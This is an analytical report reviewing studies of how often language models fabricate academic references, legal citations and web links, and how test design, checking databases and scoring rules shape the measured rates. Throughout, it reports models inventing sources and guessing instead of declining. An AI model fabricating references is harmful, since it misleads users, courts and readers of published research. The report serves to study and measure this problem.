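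The three added models also complicated the contrast between base and post-trained models. When Naboulsi asked one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, for citations, its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as in a post-trained model. He does not know why. Its pre-training text may have included many questions with answers, but the experiment can't test that. In the larger set, the rate for post-trained models still rose, from 35.2% to 74.9%, but the rate for base models fell much less than before, from 11.9% to 10.1%.

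The original three base models seldom cited anything and often repeated the prompt instead of answering it, so their low rates don't mean that they were more careful. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues predicts errors in what a base model states, so it doesn't predict wrong citations from a model that cites no work.

Some of the rise among post-trained models occurs because an answer with more references has more chances to include a fabricated one. If each reference has a 40% chance of being fabricated and the errors are independent, an answer with two references has a 64% chance of containing at least one fabrication. Across all twelve original models, the request for citations raised the average number per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. In the set of fifteen, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.8 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. After Naboulsi adjusted for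 the number of citations, this factor fell to 2.3. The adjustment does not cleanly separate the number of citations from other causes, but it suggests that much of the effect came from citing more.

Instruction-following could explain all of this without any reward for fabrication. Post-training teaches a model to do what the user asks. If the user asks for two citations and the model can't look anything up, it may well produce two anyway, real or not. The three-paragraph prompt rules out length as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out instruction-following because it was a different request. To tell whether instruction-following or a reward for fabrication is responsible, researchers would have to change the reward during training, for example by penalizing fabricated references, and compare the resulting models.

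The results from the prompt that invited uncertainty also fit the instruction-following explanation. With that prompt, 32% of answers contained a citation, compared with 68% for the question alone. The models evidently could omit references when the instruction allowed it, although the effect varied widely between models. These percentages don't show whether the models dropped mainly false references or real ones as well.

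If models fabricate references largely because they follow instructions, asking for a fixed number of sources can cause fabrication. Many studies that measure fabricated references, including those by Walters and Wilder and by Smith and colleagues, ask for a fixed number. Their rates describe responses to such requests, and a user who explicitly allows fewer references, or none, may see fewer fabrications.

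The absolute rates in Naboulsi's experiment are also uncertain. To test his checking procedure, he labeled 150 citations by hand, and no one else labeled them. About 78% of the citations the procedure flagged as fabricated were fabricated in his judgment, and it flagged about 78% of those he judged fabricated. Partway through the work, the language model that did the checking also began flagging more citations as fabricated, for reasons he could not establish. He found no clear evidence that this change distorted the comparisons between prompts or training stages, so those are more reliable than the rates. He also found a signal in one model's internal activity that helps separate fabricated from real references, but he does not conclude that the model knows the difference.

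The main experiment included no closed commercial models. In an earlier pilot with one such model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asking for a longer answer led to slightly more fabrication than asking for citations. The central finding may therefore not hold for the chatbots most people use.

### How often current models guess

For current commercial models, the closest evidence on guessing comes from a test of factual recall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The firm, which compares AI models, reports a "hallucination rate" that is really a rate of guessing:

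guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort and, at high effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was only 4% at medium effort, so the setting can matter a great deal.

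The test also has a net score. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained at the test's launch that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its guessing rate of 11% applies to the other 42%, so about 5% of all its answers were wrong, and its net score was 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a guessing rate of 50%, which implies that about 65% of its answers were correct and 17% were wrong. Claude would have ranked higher on a test that counted only correct answers, but the penalty for wrong answers put Gemini ahead. The scoring rule can therefore determine which of two leading models ranks higher, as Kalai and colleagues' argument suggests.

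A model can have a low guessing rate without broad knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The rates are also not perfectly comparable, because a model that answers more questions correctly has a harder set left to guess on or decline. And they don't measure how often models fabricate references, since a model that declines a factual question might still fabricate when a user demands five references.

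Developers can change how much a model guesses from one release to the next. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also guessed more often than the earlier Gemini 4 Argon when it had no correct answer, although it answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly.

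## How often references are fabricated

In a 2026 test of recall from memory, Topaz and colleagues collected 24,518 responses from 26 models and found that 55.4% contained a fabricated reference. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, and the five models released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3%. Other studies from the same year report rates from almost zero to 95%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked for and how they checked the answers.

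### Filling a gap in a biomedical paper

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply its title, authors, journal, year and identifier. The models had no web search. Fifty of the removed references were fabrications that the team had earlier found in print, and the other 19 were real.

The models did not have to find the original reference. Any paper with a matching title in one of four indexes counted as real, whether or not it supported the passage. Each response had one of four outcomes:

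| Outcome | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title matches a real paper and an identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title matches a real paper but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches no paper in the indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model supplies no reference | 1.7% |

Many of the verifiable references were corrupted. They had the right journal 97% of the time and the right year 96% of the time, but the right author list only 52% of the time. Most of the wrong lists included the invented coauthors described earlier. Shortened lists ending in "et al." counted as correct if the names given were right, so abbreviation does not explain these errors. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field, compared with 31.8% of responses from the 2026 models.

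Two models can cite real papers about as often as each other but differ widely in how accurately they give the details. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a verifiable reference in 77.6% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.6%, but Opus named the authors correctly in 79% of those references and Sonnet in 29%. Opus got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, the best result of any model, and Sonnet in 19.9%.

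The 55.4% average depends on which models the researchers chose. When the test included several sizes of a developer's models, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. For Meta's Llama 4 models, the verifiable share was 2.2% for the smaller Scout and 36.5% for the larger Maverick. Ministral 3B, a very small model from Mistral, had the 98.4% fabrication rate and gave no verifiable references. Size mattered more than whether a developer had published a model's parameters. The open model DeepSeek-R1 fabricated 33.6% of the time, less often than 10 of the 15 proprietary models.

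The results barely changed when Topaz and colleagues adjusted for the mix of passages. This matters because the 50 passages with a fabricated original may be an unfair test, since perhaps no real paper fits them. The models also rarely repeated the published fabrication. The titles they gave had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. This suggests that models mostly compose new false references, although some of the papers may have appeared too late to be in the models' training text.

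### How declining changes a rate

The lowest fabrication rate in the study, 10.2%, belongs to Claude Opus 4.8, which declined 52.1% of the prompts. It therefore supplied a reference in only 47.9% of its responses, and the rate among those is

10.2 / 47.9 = 21.3%

Someone who made 100 such requests could expect about 52 refusals, 38 references to real papers and 10 fabricated references. Fabricated references would result from about one in ten requests but make up about one in five of the references the user received.

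The choice between these rates can change which model looks best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of its responses and declined fewer than 3% of requests, so at most 13.4% of the references it supplied were fabricated. Opus 4.8 had a lower fabrication rate than Sonnet per request but a higher one per reference supplied. If Opus 4.8 declined mainly when its recall was weak, forcing it to answer would probably raise its rate above 21.3%.

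Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of prompts, while each of the other 24 models declined fewer than 3%. For those 24 models, the two rates are nearly the same.

### Lists of papers on a topic

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for whole reading lists, rather than one missing reference, in 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt demanded 10, 20 or 30 references in a strict machine-readable format, which left the model no room to decline. Of the 331,809 references the researchers could read, 50.3% matched no real title. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with GPT-5 at 50.9%. The checking seems reliable, because a manual review of 800 references found only eight mistakes.

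Web search was turned on for about half of the requests in that study, which also asked the model to reason step by step. Xu and colleagues saw no consistent effect from these settings, but the rates combine recall from memory with any searching the models did.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Most were the small, cheap models in their families, and he excluded the largest ones and those built for reasoning. He classed 41.7% of 69,557 citations as hallucinated. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, 11.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, 56.8%.

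Those figures include an easier task, in which Naser gave the model a list of papers and asked it to pick the five most relevant. His other prompts asked it to recall papers on a topic. He also reports rates of 74.1% for requests for recent papers and 55.0% for requests for "seminal" ones. These cannot average to 41.7%, so they most likely cover only the requests to recall papers, though Naser does not state which citations they include.

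The counts support this reading. With 101 topics, two wordings and three repetitions, each model received 606 requests to recall papers. The total number of responses is large enough to include another 606 per model in which the model picked from a list. The recall prompt asked for at least eight papers and the list prompt for five, so a model that gave exactly those numbers would produce 606 × 8 + 606 × 5 = 7,878 citations. GPT-4o-mini produced 7,824 and Mistral Small 3 produced 7,976. For models like these, nearly two fifths of the citations probably came from lists of papers that Naser supplied.

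GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 citations. If it picked five papers from every list, 3,030 of them came from the lists and only about 525 from memory. Its 11.4% fabrication rate would then mostly reflect copying from a list, and its rate from memory could be much higher. Naser suggests that the model may have cited only when confident, which could be true.

Naser also ran a control in which he did not request citations. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, and he concludes that requesting citations causes the fabrication. The control can't support that conclusion, because its instructions told the models not to cite papers, authors or references. The result shows only that the models followed that instruction, not what they do when a prompt doesn't mention sources. In Naboulsi's experiment, 68% of answers to a plain question contained a citation, although his questions were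 about particular works, so citations were a natural response.

### Statutes and other closed lists

A study of Thai law found much lower rates. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models the facts of real court cases and asked for a verdict, reasons and the applicable statute sections. In one setting, the models had no search tool and cited every section from memory. The researchers then looked up the cited sections in a collection of 5,912 Thai laws.

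| Model | Sections cited | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6,157 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4,940 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3,692 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3,995 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4,489 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 invented 0.2% of the sections it cited. At the other end, Nvidia's small open model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0%.

The leading models here are newer than any that Topaz, Xu or Naser tested, and better recall may account for part of the gap. The task is also easier in one respect, because a country has a limited number of laws and each law numbers its sections. A model that has learned a law's name and rough length can guess a section number that exists, while a guessed paper title almost never exists. The errors fit this explanation, since 16,209 of the 19,815 invented citations from all 33 models named a law that does not exist and only 3,606 named a real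 law with a section it lacks.

Models often cite sections of law that exist but are the wrong ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the models' citations with the sections the court had relied on, using an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's citations that were right with the share of the court's sections that the model found. A perfect score is 1. Without search, the models from the large providers scored between 0.26 and 0.60.

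In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested models on a task where they could not fabricate a source. Each item gave them a passage from a US court opinion and five real holdings, which are statements of what a court decided. The models had to pick the holding that the passage cited or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the right holding with one from another case, so "none" was the correct answer. Six ordinary language models, most of them small and all run with low or no reasoning, picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these items. Limiting a model to real sources prevents fabricated references, but the model can still choose a source that does not support the point.

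### Whether newer ChatGPT models fabricate less

Demir also repeats a claim that legal citation errors have not fallen steadily from one ChatGPT model to the next. The original evidence is in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), which tested eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. Each model received the same 92 prompts, which asked for legal documents similar to filings in which courts had found invented citations.

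The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. Liu and colleagues checked them all in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page number to another, so the count includes corrupted references.

The rate was about 25% for GPT-3.5, fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, and then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Demir's claim is therefore correct as worded, but the models had still improved since GPT-3.5, as GPT-5.1's rate was about a quarter of GPT-3.5's. The series ends in 2025, before the GPT-6 models.

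Liu and colleagues do not establish why the rate rose. Newer models cite less famous cases, which are harder to recall, and this may be part of the reason, but it can't be the only one. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, and its cases had been cited a median of more than 500 times. The GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases, with a median as low as 105, yet had the lowest error rates. The newer models also put more citations in each document, so a reader has more to check even when the rate stays the same.

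Naser found that models from another developer had also got worse. The fabrication rate was 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, up from 48.8% for the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

### Why rates from different studies don't match

Two models appear in both large tests of reading lists, and their results are hard to reconcile:

| | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Naser, strict matching | 28.9% | 33.5% |
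| Naser, looser matching | 14.0% | 11.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | 14.2% | 45.8% |

In one study, DeepSeek fabricated references less than a third as often as Llama. In the other, which model did better depended on how closely a citation had to match a real record.

Naser scored each citation from 0 to 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. In his main results, he counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. A citation with the exact title, half the right authors and the wrong year would score 70, so it would count as hallucinated even though it is a corrupted reference to a real paper. With the threshold at 65, the overall hallucination rate falls from 41.7% to about 17%.

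The lower figure is probably closer to the share of fabricated references. Naser used a language model with web search to look up 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it classified 71 as real. Topaz and Xu, by contrast, used only the title to decide whether a reference was fabricated, so wrong authors or years did not raise their rates.

Fabrication rates can vary as much by subject as by model. Naser's rates ranged from 26.6% for AI to 50.1% for structural engineering. In Xu's study, the average across all models was 28.8% for computation and language and 80.2% for digital libraries. DeepSeek fabricated 2.6% of its references on computer vision, but 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. Models recall rare works less well, so a test with many narrow topics will produce a high rate.

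Models also fabricate more references when asked for recent work. Every model in Naser's study did worse when he asked for advances from 2020 to 2025 than when he asked for the most influential papers on the same topic. Recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions, and some appeared after the model's training ended. Xu and colleagues sorted references by the year the model gave and found that 27.6% of those dated 2000 were false, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Part of that rise may come from models putting recent dates on papers they invent.

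Small details of a prompt can also distort the result. In Xu's study, Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, had a 100% fabrication rate for references on artificial intelligence. The prompt contained example papers, and the researchers read the output and found that the model had pieced together most of its references from those examples. Naser's recall prompt contained two instructions that conflict if a model is confident of fewer than eight papers: "Only cite papers you are confident exist. List at least 8 papers."

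A reference can also look fabricated because the database used to check it is incomplete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that in law, the database's coverage determines the hallucination rates that researchers report. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022, when chatbots were not yet common, and CourtListener had no record of 2,854 of them. A checker that relied on CourtListener alone would therefore have flagged about 10% of the lawyers' citations. That is eight times the rate Liu and colleagues measured for the best version of GPT-4o, which they could establish only by also using Westlaw.

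### Fabricated references in published papers

Researchers have also counted the fabricated references that reach publication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles.

Some real references have no match in a database, for example because of a misprint or an obscure source. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of references with no matching title before chatbots came into wide use, and treated any later increase as an estimate of fabrication. They did not label individual references as fabricated. By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and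 humanities.

They estimate that these four collections gained at least 146,932 nonexistent citations in 2025. The data end in August, so the figure assumes the trend continued to the end of the year. They consider it conservative because their matching tolerated misspellings and ignored errors outside the title. But the estimate would also include any real references that became harder to match after 2022.

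Topaz's group used a different method in a May 2026 audit in *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP, the group took the references in PubMed Central's open-access papers, looked up each one's identifier, and compared the record with the title in the reference list. If the two differed and the title was in none of four indexes, the group counted the reference as fabricated. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Most of the affected papers had only one or two such references, but in a 2025 article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the group could check were fabricated.

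Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports outside researchers' criticisms of the audit behind that figure. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that produces medical reviews, wanted more detail on the audit's AI-assisted method, which the audit team had validated on 500 records. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, objected that the audit did not separate references that mattered to a paper's conclusions from incidental ones. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers by February 2026.

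The two projects' figures differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 nonexistent citations in August 2025 alone, while the *Lancet* audit found 4,046 in just over three years. The audit covered only the open-access part of the collection, and its comparison left out about 29 million of its 126 million references. These probably included fabricated references with a missing or dead identifier, so the *Lancet* figures are better read as a count of clear cases than as an estimate of the total.

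Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from leading AI and computer security conferences. Their software flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references as suspicious, and 16 assistants spent a month checking them. The assistants found that 1,301 were real academic works and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. Of the remaining 739, they could find no trace of 603, and 136 cited real works with serious errors. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Some of the untraceable references appeared before ChatGPT was released, so chatbots can't be responsible for all of them.

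### Why published errors don't give a model's error rate

A published reference list contains only the errors that nobody caught, mixed with many references that people found without a chatbot. Roughly,

share of published references that are fabricated = a × b × c

where a is the share of references that authors took from a chatbot, b is the share of those that the chatbot fabricated, and c is the share of fabricated references that survive checking. The audits measure only the product. The 0.27% in PubMed Central could mean that 5% of references came from chatbots, 54% of those were fabricated, and 10% of the fabrications survived. It could equally mean that 27% came from chatbots, 5% of those were fabricated, and 20% survived. The chatbot's error rate is more than ten times as high in the first case as in the second.

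The rise in published fabricated references since 2023 doesn't show that models became worse. If twice as many authors use chatbots for references and the models fabricate a third less often, the number of published fabrications still goes up by a third. Zhao and colleagues found more nonexistent citations in research fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which is consistent with growing use causing the rise.

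Zhao's and Topaz's groups both saw a sharp increase in fabricated references from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. To explain the delay, Topaz's group points to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. But Zhao and colleagues saw the same delay on preprint archives, which post papers much faster. They suggest the increase may have come with AI search and research assistants that generate citations from web content.

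The amount of checking also varies. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 usable responses, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying formatted references without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not examine references thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of nonexistent citations in papers with one author or a small team than in those with many authors. They also estimate that 79% of nonexistent citations submitted to arXiv pass its moderators. When they followed bioRxiv preprints into journals, they found that 85% of the nonexistent citations remained.

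An invented case enters court records only if a judge or an opponent notices it. Charlotin's database grew from 1,455 cases in May 2026 to 2,203 by October 19, according to Demir. More people may be using chatbots to draft filings, and courts may also be checking citations more often.

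## How often links are broken, and what checking them achieves

Most links from chatbots with web search work. Rao and colleagues found that 5% to 18% of links did not resolve in products from 2024 and 2025, and newer models mostly have lower rates in tests. Some of the broken links are stale and others are invented. A program that checks each link before the user sees it can remove most of both kinds, but a working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

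### How a search ends in a dead link

A search engine answers queries from an index, which stores the text and addresses of pages that a program called a crawler visited earlier. When a chatbot searches, it receives addresses and extracts from that index, not from the live web. This can produce dead links in several ways.

The index may be out of date. OtterlyAI, a company that sells software for tracking which pages AI products cite, explains that a deleted page stays in an index until the crawler returns to that address, which can take weeks or months. Crawlers return least often to obscure pages. Until the crawler returns, the model can copy the address correctly and the link will still fail. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of the pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 are no longer accessible.

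The model may also write an address from memory instead of copying it. Law (2025) bases this hypothesis in *How Often Do AI Assistants Hallucinate Links?* partly on visits to the website of his employer, Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. Chatbots had sent people to a "newsletter" page and an "internal links" page in the blog section. Both addresses are plausible because Ahrefs has a newsletter and writes about links, but neither page exists.

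Another hypothesis, which Rao and colleagues proposed for systems that read many pages, is that the model blends several real addresses into a false one.

Invented addresses can spread to other websites. Deda (2025), in *ChatGPT is twice as likely to lead users to broken links*, reports that ChatGPT sent visitors to about 70 nonexistent pages on the site of SE Ranking, another search-marketing company, over three months. Other websites had linked to about 20 of them. Law suspects that people publish chatbot text containing invented links, and that crawlers then follow the links and record the addresses.

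The best evidence on how often each of these happens comes from *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of chats donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with the search results behind the answers. About 95% of the links that ChatGPT and Claude cited after a search matched an address in the results, as did more than 99% of Grok's. DeepSeek's records can only show links that match. An address that the model misremembered or blended would not match, so these two errors together can explain at most about one in twenty links in these chats.

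The share without a match was about 11% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.1% and 2.5% for two versions of GPT-5.2. Newer products seem to copy addresses more consistently, which leaves outdated indexes as the main source of dead links.

### Testing 23,000 links

Rao and colleagues wrote a program that tests each link in three steps:

1. It requests the page, identifying itself as an ordinary browser.
2. If the site returns an error or the connection fails, it counts the link as non-resolving. It makes an exception for the error code 403, "access forbidden", which many publishers send to any automated visitor.
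3. It then looks for a copy from any date in the Wayback Machine, the web archive that Rao and colleagues use to tell stale links from invented ones.

They ran this test on answers to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The benchmark's creators had already collected the answers. Eight of the ten systems were chatbots with search, and the other two were deep research agents, which search repeatedly, read many pages and write a long report.

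| System | Links | Non-resolving | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
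| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The differences between the GPT models are small compared with the uncertainty. GPT-4.1's 5.4% comes from about 18 links, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

DRBench also held answers from 13 other systems, which Rao and colleagues left out for lack of usable data. The test classed every link from three of these systems as invented, and the researchers concluded that those three had probably not searched the web. The range of 3% to 13% therefore applies to systems that seemed to search, and some products may have done much worse.

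### Whether the invented share is a minimum

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links conservative lower bounds, mainly because their test ignores pages that return a 403 error, some of which may not exist. But when they opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 99.7% existed, though most were behind a paywall or a block on automated visitors. Ignoring them therefore hides very few broken links.

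The rates may not be lower bounds, because the test can also class real pages as invented. If a page disappears before the archive saves it, its link looks the same as one that never worked. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this error in the same passage where they claim a lower bound.

Temporary failures can have the same effect. In the browser check, about half of the links that had failed to connect led to a site that was clearly running. The main test counts a failed connection as non-resolving, so it would class such a page as invented if the archive had no copy. Conversely, an invented link can look stale because the archive sometimes saves an error page at an address that never had any content. The estimated share of invented links could therefore be too high or too low.

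Data from Amani and colleagues suggest that the overcount is considerable. They used the same archive test on the donated chats, but counted a link as broken only if the site reported that the page was missing or removed. The test classed 2.0% of ChatGPT links that matched a search result as invented, compared with only 1.0% of links that matched no result, which the model may have written itself.

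If the test mainly caught addresses the model made up, the second figure should be much higher than the first. But 97% of the ChatGPT links it classed as invented came from the search engine. Most were probably real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them, and a few may have been false addresses the engine picked up from other websites.

A study can therefore classify 1% or 2% of links as invented even if the model invented none. This could explain much of the 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 3.5% for OpenAI's agent, especially since Rao and colleagues counted more kinds of error as broken. The 13.3% for Google's agent is too high to explain easily this way.

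### Two deep research agents

Google's agent cited an average of 113 links per question, and OpenAI's cited 41. At the measured rates, a typical Google report contained about 15 invented links and 6 stale ones, compared with one or two invented and about 3 stale in a typical OpenAI report.

Rao and colleagues pooled the links from two deep research agents and found that 10.7% were invented, compared with 4.8% for the eight chatbots. They suggest that repeated searching and summarizing may compound errors. But Google's agent supplied 73% of the pooled links, so the comparison mostly reflects one product and is weak evidence about deep research in general. The rate for OpenAI's agent was below the chatbots' average. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI allows its agent to cite only pages it has opened, which would explain the lower rate.

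About 65% of the non-resolving links from OpenAI's agent were stale, meaning they had once worked, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign of real searching. That inference is reasonable, since a made-up address will seldom match one that used to work, but it is not certain. A model can also reproduce a real address from its training text, and the page may have moved since. Law mentions this as a likely source of some dead links.

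None of the roughly 109 non-resolving links from the four GPT models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues consider this consistent with models that write addresses without relying on their search results. But it is surprising that none of the links were stale, because almost any set of search results includes some old pages. The cause could also be technical. For example, if a product adds a tracking code to the end of each address, the archive may have no copy under the longer address.

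A stale link is a less serious problem for a reader than an invented one, because an archived copy usually shows what the page contained. An invented link has no archived copy, so the reader has to search for the source by title or start again from the claim. Developers can prevent invented links by allowing a product to cite only pages it has opened. Those pages may still disappear after the product has read them, but developers can reduce stale links by using a more current index or checking each link just before the answer appears.

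### Links from 2,177 expert questions

Rao and colleagues ran a larger test with ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. They gave the questions to three models with search and collected 168,021 links, of which 8.2% did not resolve. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These links came from the source records that each company's search tool returned, not from the text of the answers. The models had little opportunity to alter them, so the 8.2% mainly measures the search tools. It also indicates that a model can receive many dead links before it starts writing.

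The order of the two worst models depends on how Rao and colleagues treated Reddit, which blocks rapid automated requests. Reddit links made up 18% of GPT-5.1's links and almost none of the other models'. After checking some of the Reddit links by hand, they counted them all as working. Without Reddit links, GPT-5.1's broken-link rate is 10.4%, higher than Claude's.

Failure rates also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Medicine had one of the highest rates at 10.8%, perhaps partly because health organizations often revise guidelines and reorganize their sites. But 17.4% of Claude's medical links failed, compared with 5.3% of Gemini's, so the choice of search tool may matter more than the subject.

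GPT-5.1's search returned 46 links per question and Gemini's returned 11, and GPT-5.1's links failed twice as often. This doesn't establish that longer lists cause more errors, because the comparison covers only three models, which differ in many other ways.

### Links that users see

The highest rates come from a test in which each query had only one correct page. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search chatbots excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

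The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the chatbots it tested answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly. Grok 3 linked to an error page for 154 of its 200 queries. More than half of the responses from Grok 3 and Gemini contained a fabricated or broken link, and the other chatbots gave such links far less often. Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's home page instead of the article.

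The researchers did not look for archived copies, so they could not tell links that had once worked from links the chatbots invented. But the articles were online and easy to find, and Grok 3 often identified the right article and still gave a false address, which an outdated index is unlikely to explain. Some publishers in the test had blocked the chatbots' crawlers, which made the task harder. The researchers also ran each query only once.

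Everyday use produces far fewer dead links. Law counted them in two ways, using data on about 16 million addresses. For links people had clicked, he looked for pages with "404" or "not found" in the title. For all links chatbots had cited, he used the last status Ahrefs' crawler had recorded. Deda asked ChatGPT 100,000 search-style questions and requested each page it cited. Both also counted dead links in Google's ordinary search results, as a rough guide to how many links fail without a chatbot involved.

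| Share of links leading to a missing page | ChatGPT | Google search |
|---|---|---|
| Law, clicked links | 1.01% | 0.15% |
| Law, cited links | 2.38% | 0.84% |
| Deda, cited links | 1.22% | 0.65% |

Ahrefs and SE Ranking both sell companies tools for monitoring their visibility in search, so they benefit from interest in the problem. But both sets of figures show that ChatGPT's links fail more often than Google's, and Law tells website owners that the effect on their traffic is small.

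Law's method probably misses many invented links. Ahrefs' crawler had a record of only 62% of the addresses that ChatGPT cited, and an address that never existed is the least likely to be in its records. The other chatbots did better than ChatGPT in his count of cited links. Gemini and Perplexity had broken-link rates of 0.86% and 0.87%, almost the same as Google's, and Law suggests that both may take their links from Google's index.

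OtterlyAI reports a much higher figure for seven AI products, with 8.7% of cited addresses leading to a missing page. Its headline figure of 19.3% also includes sites that did not respond and redirects, which often take the reader to the right page. The company says in one place that it checked 20 million addresses and in another that it checked about a third of them, so its numbers deserve less weight.

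### Models from 2026

Amani and colleagues also gave 1,000 prompts from the donated chats to newer models. They tested the links in the answers in the same way as the links in the chats themselves:

| Source of the links | Links | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 534 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,790 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 4,406 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT, donated chats | 168,510 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
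| Claude, donated chats | 5,668 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Grok, donated chats | 1,950 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek, donated chats | 7,610 | 1.7% | 1.0% |

GPT-5.3 cited so few links partly because it searched for only 140 of the prompts, while Claude searched for 825. Between 7% and 12% of the links in each row returned some other error or no response, and Amani and colleagues did not classify these links.

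These rates are well below the 5% to 18% that Rao and colleagues found, but not all of the difference reflects improvement. Amani and colleagues counted only pages that the site reported as missing or removed, not failed connections or server errors. Their prompts were everyday requests, and each answer cited only a few links.

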